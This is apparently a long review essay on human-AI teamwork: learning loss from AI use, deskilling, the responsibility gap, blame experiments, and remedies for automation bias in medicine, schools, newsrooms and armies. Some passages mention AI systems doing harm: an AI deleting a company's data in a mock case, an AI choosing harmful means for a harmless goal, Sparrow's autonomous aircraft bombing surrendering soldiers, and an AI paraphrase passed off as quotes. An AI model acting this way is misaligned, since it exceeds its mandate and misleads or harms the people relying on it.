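| | Practice grades, compared with textbooks and notes | Exam grades, compared with textbooks and notes |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT Base** | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| **GPT Tutor** | 127% higher | No significant difference |

*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most pupils with GPT Base simply asked it for the answer, and it was right only 51% of the time. The researchers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solutions, so it differed from GPT Base in two ways. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm came from copying instead of thinking, and how much from copying wrong answers. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which should reduce the harm from wrong answers but may make copying more tempting.

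Pupils who used GPT Base believed they had learned as much as the others. Those who used GPT Tutor believed they had done better than the others, although their exam grades were about the same. Because each exam came straight after practice, the experiment shows that pupils failed to learn the material in a lesson, but it does not show that they never acquired a skill.

Two observational studies cover longer periods. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese pupils for 30 months and compared changes in their results as they took up AI at different times. Homework took 30% less time and scores on it rose by 18%, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. On high-stakes entrance exams, the full loss took about two years to appear, much longer than most experiments last. The losses were concentrated among the roughly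 80% of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast and scored highly on it. Users who spent about as long on homework as non-users lost little.

Pupils reported their own AI use, and some may have turned to AI because they had begun to struggle, which would exaggerate its effect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by comparing types of problem instead of users and non-users. On a widely used American maths platform, students can paste word problems into a chatbot but have to work graph problems by hand. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems.

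In supervised tests, their odds of answering word problems correctly also fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have got 60% right would get about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain without AI. The 25% estimate of lost knowledge is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no loss to a 44% fall in the odds.

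### When AI improves learning

Several experiments from 2026 found the opposite. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest. The researchers asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, which had 7,200 students in total, and randomly assigned classes to start using the tools at once or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 when they compared students. The smaller gain would move an average student to about the 60th percentile.

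Most instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. This fits the Turkish results, but the trial was too small to show which designs worked. Students in the classes that waited could presumably use ordinary chatbots, so the trial probably compared well-designed AI with whatever students were already doing, rather than with no AI. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a smaller gain from practice that adapted to each student instead of following a fixed sequence, of 0.15 standard deviations on a written exam taken without AI.

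Even an ordinary chatbot can help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study and write an essay on an unfamiliar topic. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the second difference could be due to chance.

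These students had a fixed amount of time and nearly all used it, whereas the Chinese pupils could stop as soon as they finished their homework. If AI raised what a pupil learns per minute by 20% but cut her study time by 30%, she would learn 16% less overall. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes caution that their result does not imply that widespread AI use will raise learning.

How students used AI seemed to matter too. Students who had AI do the work handed in much better essays than students without AI, but did no better when they wrote unaided a week later. Few students worked this way, and they had chosen to, so they may have been less interested in the topic. Six experiments reviewed by Contractor and Reyes provide better evidence, because they randomly varied how people were steered to use the same AI. In four of them, encouraging people to keep doing the thinking raised later test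 scores.

Convenience may lead people to rely more on AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment, people asked the AI for help more often when help was easier to get, and those who asked did worse after the help stopped. Part of that difference may be because weaker solvers asked more often. But the results suggest that making answers slightly harder to get may affect how much people learn, as well as how often they ask.

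### Professionals, newsrooms and armies

Working adults can also fail to learn when they use AI. Fan describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library. They scored 17% lower on a later quiz than engineers who had worked without AI, and did not finish significantly faster. Experienced workers may be less vulnerable. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may learn from a draft because they can see what is good about it, although the result does not establish this.

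No published study seems to have tested the unaided skills of reporters, editors or soldiers before and after they began using AI. The idea that AI erodes skill in journalism and defence therefore rests on concern and analogy. For journalists, the nearest measured comparison is probably patent lawyers. Surveys of journalists or officers would not settle the question, because respondents may misjudge their own skills, as the Turkish pupils badly misjudged their own learning.

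The reporter in Bergen could check an AI summary within a couple of minutes because he had reported the story himself. A junior reporter who has mostly edited machine drafts may never learn which questions to ask a source, and so may not notice when an answer is missing. To test whether this happens, a newsroom could have new reporters research and write a story without AI every few months, and compare them with recruits at a newsroom that uses AI less.

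For defence, the usual analogy is with pilots. In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and colleagues cite Haslbeck and Hoermann's 2016 paper, *Flying the needles*, as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual flying skills. Like pilots, the crew of an automated air-defence system may have to take over suddenly after long periods of automated operation. The analogy is looser for an intelligence analyst, because flying by hand is partly a physical skill, whereas identifying a disguised vehicle takes knowledge and judgement, which may fade at a different rate.

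Military AI also faces enemies who try to make it fail, a threat that pilots seldom face with their automation. An enemy who can jam or deceive the AI will do so when failure would do the most harm, and the people who have to take over may not have worked without it for months. Armies could measure the loss of skill by switching the AI off in some exercises and comparing units that use it every day with units that do not.

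### Skills that people may be able to give up

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in colonoscopy with calculators and autopilots. They argue that handing part of a task to a reliable machine becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the machine is unavailable, degraded or misleading.

Teams need different fallbacks for an AI that stops working and one that misleads them. If the software stops working, everyone knows, and a clinic can postpone an examination or send the patient to a colleague who has kept the skill. If it misses a growth, nobody will turn to the fallback unless the doctor can still spot the growth herself. Giving up a skill is therefore safest where failures are obvious and the work can wait. A reporter whose transcription software fails can replay the recording, but a missile crew may have only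 seconds to notice that something is wrong.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile also depends on how much the AI adds. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they get AI, and afterwards in 34% with it and 22% without it. Overall, the clinic then finds adenomas in more patients than before if it uses AI in more than half of examinations. In the Polish data, however, the detection rate with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than the unassisted rate in the same months but 3.1 points lower than the unassisted rate before AI arrived. The first comparison suggests that the AI helped, but the second suggests that the clinics lost by adopting it, unless the patients had changed.

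Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could affect randomised trials of AI in general. If the doctors who perform the unassisted examinations are already used to AI, the trial compares AI with doctors whose skills have declined, which makes AI look more useful than it is. A hospital deciding which skills its staff can do without would need to know how well the staff performed before they had AI.

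Giving up a skill is also easier to justify for experienced staff than for trainees. An experienced doctor may be able to recover a faded skill with practice, but someone who never had it would have to learn it from the beginning, possibly from colleagues who no longer use it. Early evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging than the evidence from Turkish classrooms. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could account for the result.

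## Who is responsible when the team fails

A doctor whose skills have faded may still be the person a patient sues when the software misses a growth. Whether that is fair depends on what she could have done about it, and on what the hospital and the software's maker could have done. Discussions of such cases often run together three different problems:

- An *accountability gap* exists when there is nobody whom others can fairly or effectively hold to answer for a harm.
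- A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.
- *Moral outsourcing* occurs when a person uses a system's advice to feel less responsible for their own decision.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, introduced the idea of a moral crumple zone after studying well-known accidents with automated systems. The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* quotes her comparison with a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. The column applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and to the safety driver in Uber's self-driving car. An accident is both an accountability gap and a moral crumple zone if nobody deserves the blame but the operator gets it anyway.

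### The responsibility-gap argument

The best-known argument that such gaps exist comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has that control and foresight over a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory.
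3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Matthias illustrates the first premise with a candle. Someone who burns down his house through normal use of a candle is responsible, because he knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

The second premise is about machines whose behaviour is not fixed in this way. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The maker also could not have ruled out errors, because the lift learns by trial and error.

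Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would learn. The commander's orders influenced the aircraft's choice but did not determine it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow also holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for its deaths, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

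He thinks a version of the problem arises even when a person has the final say. A fighter pilot may rely on a computer that turns radar data into icons for friend and foe. If the computer marks a friendly aircraft as a foe and the pilot shoots it down, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible.

### Objections to the premises

The second premise is doubtful for most of today's human-AI teams. Unlike the lift, the language models that doctors and reporters use do not usually retrain themselves on the job. Their individual outputs are still hard to predict, but a person can foresee that some will contain errors. Matthias describes cancer-detection software whose programmer made it prone to false alarms so that it would miss fewer cancers. The programmer clearly foresaw those false alarms. Matthias rightly objects that a statistical forecast is no guarantee against error, but people answer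 for many risks that they knowingly take.

Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, but he denies that the officer would be responsible for the actions of a weapon that really chose its own targets. He compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who can make decisions but cannot bear full responsibility for them, and whom no commander fully controls. The comparison arguably counts against him, since most people would blame whoever sent the child to fight. By the same reasoning, commanders, employers and makers remain answerable for choosing to use or sell a system they cannot fully control.

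Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the first premise. He discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver caused the death and, like all drivers, had a duty to guard against accidents. Kiener thinks this is enough to make the driver answerable, meaning that the parents can demand an explanation and he owes them one, even if he can only say that he did his best. If the lorry drove itself, many people, from software engineers to users, could meet the same two conditions. Kiener therefore disagrees with Matthias that there is a responsibility gap and sees an abundance of responsibility instead.

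Owing an explanation is different from deserving punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) similarly separate the culpability gap that Matthias described from gaps in accountability. If Kiener is right, somebody always owes the victim an answer, but there may still be nobody to blame. Having many answerable people also causes practical trouble, because each can point to the others.

Few people dispute the third premise for today's machines. Sparrow allows that a machine capable of real suffering could be punished, but such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life.

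Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept his moral premise that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for a weapon's actions in advance. Consent makes the arrangement fairer to that person, though it is hard to know how freely an officer consents to a duty that comes with promotion.

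Courts can also make an organisation compensate a victim without deciding that the organisation is to blame, even where philosophers think nobody is. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways. American employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and a court could treat an AI system like an employee of the company that deploys it. The second way is strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm without proof of negligence. The European Union will apply it to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

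### Where people put the blame

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how people divide blame when an AI cannot be held at fault. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two invented cases each, such as one where an AI system deleted a company's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

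Three participants who had given identical first answers in one case made different changes:

| | Victim | User | Company | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First answer of all three** | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| **Second answer, participant A** | 10% | 35% | 55% | – |
| **Second answer, participant B** | 12% | 41% | 47% | – |
| **Second answer, participant C** | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share of the fault to the company, while B divided it among the other parties roughly in proportion to their existing shares. C reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. If the damages were $100,000 and the court reduced them by the victim's share of the fault, C's change would reduce the victim's award by $15,000.

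In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user. In 26 of the 95 answers where the comparison was possible, the victim, the user or both received more than a proportional increase. These 26 answers are better evidence of misplaced blame, because a proportional increase may only reflect the participant's first opinion of the people involved. But no comparison group answered twice without the new instruction, so participants may have changed some answers just because they reconsidered.

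Other experiments suggest that working with an AI can increase the blame a person receives. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that observers held a person more responsible for a moral mistake when the person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged the AI more harshly than the user when the user set a harmless goal and the AI chose harmful means. Both results can hold, because the second experiment compared the user with the AI, not with someone who had a human teammate. The AI could take most of the blame while the user still takes more than she would have taken beside a human colleague.

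Moral outsourcing concerns people's own sense of responsibility. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People with one available response felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, but those with two, four and six did not differ significantly.

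This is weak evidence of moral outsourcing. People with only one option had less control, so they had good reason to feel less responsible. When people could choose between two options, the AI's help did not noticeably weaken their sense of responsibility for the decision. However, the participants were not professionals, and the drone crashes were not real.

### The Ars Technica retraction

On 13 February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica published a story about an AI agent that had apparently written a post attacking a software engineer. The story attributed quotations to the engineer's blog that he had never written or said. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), published two days later, called this a "serious failure of our standards" and said the site's written policy already prohibited such use of AI-generated material.

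One of the story's two authors, a senior reporter who covered AI, took full responsibility. According to his account in TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, he was working in bed with a fever and tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotes from the engineer's blog post. The tool refused because the post mentioned harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase of the engineer's words, and did not check it against the original. By the end of the month he had lost his job, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Ars Technica said it does not comment on personnel decisions.

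There was no accountability gap here. The reporter could not have predicted these specific errors, but he knew that tools like ChatGPT make mistakes, and he could have checked the quotations against a public blog post in a few minutes. He therefore had the control and foresight that Matthias requires for responsibility. His account does not suggest moral outsourcing either, because he seems to have believed the quotations were the engineer's actual words, rather than felt that ChatGPT had relieved him of responsibility for them.

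The term "moral crumple zone" fits this case only partly. The reporter had far more control over the quotations than a safety driver has over a car's software. But the site also had some control, since it could have required a second person to compare every quotation with its source. In its public statements, the site did not say whether an editor did so, or explain why the reporter was finishing a story while he had a fever. Blaming him may be fair, but it could leave the editing process unexamined.

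The case also shows the limits of a written policy, which could not stop a reporter who did not realise he was breaking it. In April, Ars Technica published a fuller version of the policy for readers. Under it, reporters may not use AI to extract or summarise anything that they then attribute to a named source, and must tell their editors when they use AI in reporting a story. They also cannot transfer responsibility for their work "to colleagues, editors, or the tools themselves". Editors who are told about AI use can then check the work, but the policy does not require them to.

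### Doctors who disagree with AI

Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows an AI's wrong advice, and for disregarding available information if she rejects its correct advice. The body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

Because there are so few real cases, most of the evidence comes from mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one of the two cases, it was bleeding in the brain:

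| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| **No mention of AI** | 56% |
| **AI also missed the bleed** | 50% |
| **AI also missed the bleed, with its false omission rate given** | about 33% |
| **AI found the bleed** | nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of AI-cleared scans that contain an abnormality. Knowing that the AI sometimes misses bleeds seems to have made people more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed.

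The AI's correct answer probably also makes the bleed look easier to find than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes a radiologist who observed, before modern AI, that once someone has pointed out an abnormality to jurors, it is hard to persuade them to excuse the doctor who missed it. An AI can point out the abnormality before the case reaches court, and according to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images.

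The order of work affects blame too. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment by some of the same researchers, with 282 participants. They judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed on a scan. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Reading a scan twice takes longer, and the experiment did not test whether it finds more bleeds.

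Treatment decisions show a milder version of the same pattern. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2021 American experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy and rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

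| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US adults** | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| **German adults** | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| **German physicians** | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. Among German physicians, it raised the rating most when the dose was nonstandard, by 0.76 points. The average rating was above the midpoint in every version, so most participants did not regard disagreement with an AI as plainly unreasonable. The data are from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

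None of these experiments reproduces a trial, in which jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate. In both brain-bleed experiments, the radiologist was wrong whenever she disagreed with the AI. Participants never judged a radiologist who had followed a false alarm and put a healthy patient through needless treatment, so the results don't measure the legal risk of doing so.

### Teachers and commanders

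A teacher who confirms an AI's mark meets both of Kiener's conditions. She helped cause the mark, and her job obliges her to guard against unfair marks. She is therefore answerable to the student even if the software made the mistake and she followed the school's procedure.

A student who appeals needs to know why the essay earned 52 and not 66, and a teacher who spent two minutes confirming the mark may not be able to explain it. If the school gave her only two minutes, it should answer for that. A school can usually correct a mark, so responsibility here mainly means explaining and re-marking, and punishment is seldom at issue.

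Punishment matters far more in war. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply when a weapon selects the wrong target by itself, because a machine cannot commit a crime. A commander may still be directly responsible for ordering the weapon's use, as with artillery. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command can settle who is responsible.

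This approach is promising for human-AI teams because it directs attention to whoever controlled the working conditions. If an intelligence officer has 20 seconds to approve a target, as anonymous Israeli officers alleged, he is the person nearest to the mistake, but the commander who demanded that pace has more control over whether anyone can catch it. An inquiry that stopped at the officer could make him a moral crumple zone, though he would still be responsible for approving a strike he knew he had not properly checked.

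### How blame affects safety

Blame also gives people reason to act differently next time. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans in which a radiologist sees nothing wrong, and five of them do contain a bleed. She overrides every flag, and all five patients sue. If juries decide as the mock jurors did, she will lose nearly four of the cases, compared with about three if she had not used the AI. If she instead orders a further test for all 100 patients, she catches the five bleeds and avoids the lawsuits, but 95 patients have a test they did not need.

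That incentive may be worth its drawbacks for brain bleeds, but it could make patients worse off when a condition seldom does harm and the follow-up test carries risks. One of the researchers quoted by Penn State says that liability discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, but the experiments measured how jurors judge radiologists, not whether radiologists change their decisions as a result.

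The opposite worry is that doctors will ignore good advice because they fear blame for following it. The chemotherapy experiment gives little support to the legal theory behind this worry. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted it about as favourably as those who refused. But doctors act on the blame they expect, which may differ from how jurors would judge them. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, reports one physician's view that a psychiatrist who trusted a machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. Such interviews show that some doctors have this fear, but not how often it leads them to reject good advice.

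Fear of punishment may also discourage people from reporting errors. According to TheWrap, the Ars Technica reporter asked the site to withdraw the story once he realised his mistake, and he still lost his job. A colleague who later finds a false quotation nobody else has noticed might stay silent. None of the experiments described here measured this effect, but it matters because incident reports are part of the evidence that a system is safe. If reports of AI errors fell after a dismissal, nobody could tell from the number alone whether staff had become more careful or more afraid to report errors.

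## Whether remedies carry over from one sector to another

Blame comes after the harm, but employers can also try to prevent failures by changing what people see and do when they work with an AI. For instance, they might show people the AI's reasons, or ask for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

Trials of the same remedy in two sectors are the strongest available test of whether those sectors share a failure mechanism, because a remedy that acts on a shared mechanism should help in both. If it helps in only one, the mechanisms may differ, or people in the other sector may lack the time to apply it properly.

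### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let people check an AI's reasoning, so that they accept good advice and reject bad advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and a short description. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

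| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Share of wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis only** | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| **Five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified** | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. If radiologists followed 90% of its right answers, that one case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 percentage points separating the two groups.

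One analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Another, limited to cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, found no significant effect. The clearest result is that the list of five options made radiologists much more likely to follow a wrong answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else.

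In education, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. The AI's verdict was right 80% of the time. These are the tutors' results:

| | No AI | AI's verdict only | Verdict with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tutor wrong when the AI was wrong** | 52% | 66% | 75% |
| **Tutor wrong when the AI was right** | 25% | 21% | 16% |
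| **Overall accuracy** | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| **Seconds per judgement** | 6.7 | 5.9 | 10.3 |

Written reasons made the tutors more likely to accept the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. For every 100 judgements, the tutors got about four more right when the AI was right and two fewer when it was wrong. The net gain was not statistically significant. If the AI had been right less than about 64% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered the tutors' accuracy.

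The usual argument against explanations is that they persuade people without helping them to check the AI's answer. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a theoretical paper, proposes that an explanation encourages people to look for evidence that fits the AI's answer, especially when they are short of time. However, in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, an experiment on understanding radiology reports, some people who had made a mistake corrected it after seeing the AI explain a wrong answer. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, explanations did not significantly change how much clinicians relied on AI.

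A 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), may explain why the two experiments differ. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem. A radiologist can look for a claimed finding on the scan, whereas a tutor given reasons why some praise was effective has little to check them against. Nobody has tested this explanation. The experiments' error rates are also not directly comparable, because anyone who is wrong on a yes-or-no question when the AI is wrong must have given the same answer as the AI, while a radiologist can be wrong in many other ways.

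The evidence from journalism comes from interviews, not trials. Fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) wanted explanations to include the sources behind a verdict. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, a link to an official statistic should help fact-checkers more than a paragraph of reasoning, because they can check the statistic quickly.

### Displayed confidence

A confidence display is supposed to direct people's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, but they base this on a single study.

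*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more encouraging trial, led from Lahore. Seventy-two doctors trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Its advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw a nudge, a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and put a traffic light beside each recommendation.

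Three AI models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, rated their confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, the gain on those cases was about 15 points, but the published abstract does not report results for flawed and sound advice separately. The trial also did not test the two parts of the nudge separately.

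The traffic light was also closer to a second opinion than to an AI's rating of its own confidence. It may work less well outside the trial, because the researchers planted the errors. Other models might easily recognise a planted error but miss one that ChatGPT makes by itself, because they would make it too.

Schools already have similar displays. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) describes marking software that labels each mark as high, medium or low confidence, so that a teacher can accept the high-confidence marks and review the rest. The paper does not test whether teachers catch more errors with these labels. Fact-checkers may have less use for them. The fact-checkers in *From Trust to Truth* (2025), which covers Germany and Ukraine, need concrete evidence, so they considered the ambiguous output of detection tools insufficient.

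West Point cadets were more willing to follow advisers described as extensively tested, which suggests that information about reliability can influence future officers. The result does not show that the information improved their decisions, because the experimenters assigned the descriptions at random, regardless of whether the advice was right.

### Judging the case first

Cognitive forcing interrupts people's quick judgements so that they have to think a case through. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea came from medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists and a pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. With AI, a common version requires people to record their own answer before they see the AI's.

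*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. On average, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the remedy may do the least for those who need it most. The versions that worked best also tended to frustrate people.

Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that improved appropriate reliance, though nearly all the studies they reviewed used lay people. *AI Watchdog* cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric emergencies. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested three ways of delaying an AI's advice, and none significantly improved overall performance compared with showing the advice immediately. When people could choose whether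 to see the advice, those who asked for it were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Those who didn't ask avoided some of the AI's errors but made more mistakes of their own.

People who commit to an answer may also hold on to it when it is wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 27 people. Participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. The association remained after adjusting for who was right. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. Making doctors decide first could therefore protect them from bad advice but reduce the benefit of good advice.

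A gentler approach is to let people choose from options instead of giving them an answer. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tried this with 228 American critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. The cases were difficult, and the AI's advice was often poor. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

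| What the physician saw | Best treatment chosen | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **No advice** | 47.1% | – |
| **One recommended treatment** | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| **Two or three options to consider** | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| **One to three options to avoid** | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format of advice differed significantly from working without advice, but a single recommendation was significantly better than a list of options to avoid. Physicians given a poor recommendation often chose a plan one step away from it, such as a different amount of fluid. These plans were usually much better than plans further away. Some physicians said that a recommendation they disagreed with made them reconsider the patient. Physicians given several options complained of conflicting suggestions.

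The less directive format worked better in an older experiment on crisis calls, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. A biased AI did not bias clinicians' decisions when it gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation. The results are compatible, because a flag can leave the decision open without giving the doctor several treatments to compare. So even within healthcare, "leave the choice to the doctor" is too vague to count as a single remedy.

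### Training and dividing the work differently

Training in AI's limits should help people who overestimate the AI, but the evidence is inconclusive. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which doctors who had taken a 20-hour course were not immune to ChatGPT's errors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Research on training doctors to recognise their own thinking errors, which did not involve AI, is also inconclusive. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which such training reduced mental health professionals' diagnostic errors, and another in which training in cognitive forcing did not help medical students.

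A teacher who learns from a general warning that 10% of an AI's marks are wrong still doesn't know which ones. The Lahore nudge may have helped because it combined a general warning with a signal about the particular case.

Organisations can also change how people and AI divide the work. This seems to have worked in the MASAI breast-screening trial, where it made better use of radiologists' time, and with the Turkish maths tutor, which withheld answers so that pupils had to practise. Because the two changes addressed different problems, they do not show that one remedy works in both sectors.

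Elsewhere, the AI usually goes first and a professional decides. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) quotes a teacher who compares AI to a new teaching assistant whose marks she still reviews. *FAccT-Checked* (2026) describes newsrooms that use AI to flag possible problems in data and leave complex decisions to journalists. Neither paper compares this arrangement with another way of dividing the work.

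### What friction costs

Written reasons added about 4.4 seconds to each judgement a tutor made. For 1,000 judgements, this adds up to a little over an hour, which a school might accept for an important exam. Participants in the aircraft-identification task had seven or ten seconds in all, so the same delay would have taken about half their time. An air-defence crew facing a real missile could not stop to write down an independent assessment first.

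A delay meant to reduce doctors' reliance on AI could increase it if the hospital does not allow more time for each case, because doctors may rush the rest of the work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure raised the weight of the AI's estimate in pathology experts' final answers from 0.41 to 0.48, and lowered the weight of their own estimate from 0.57 to 0.50.

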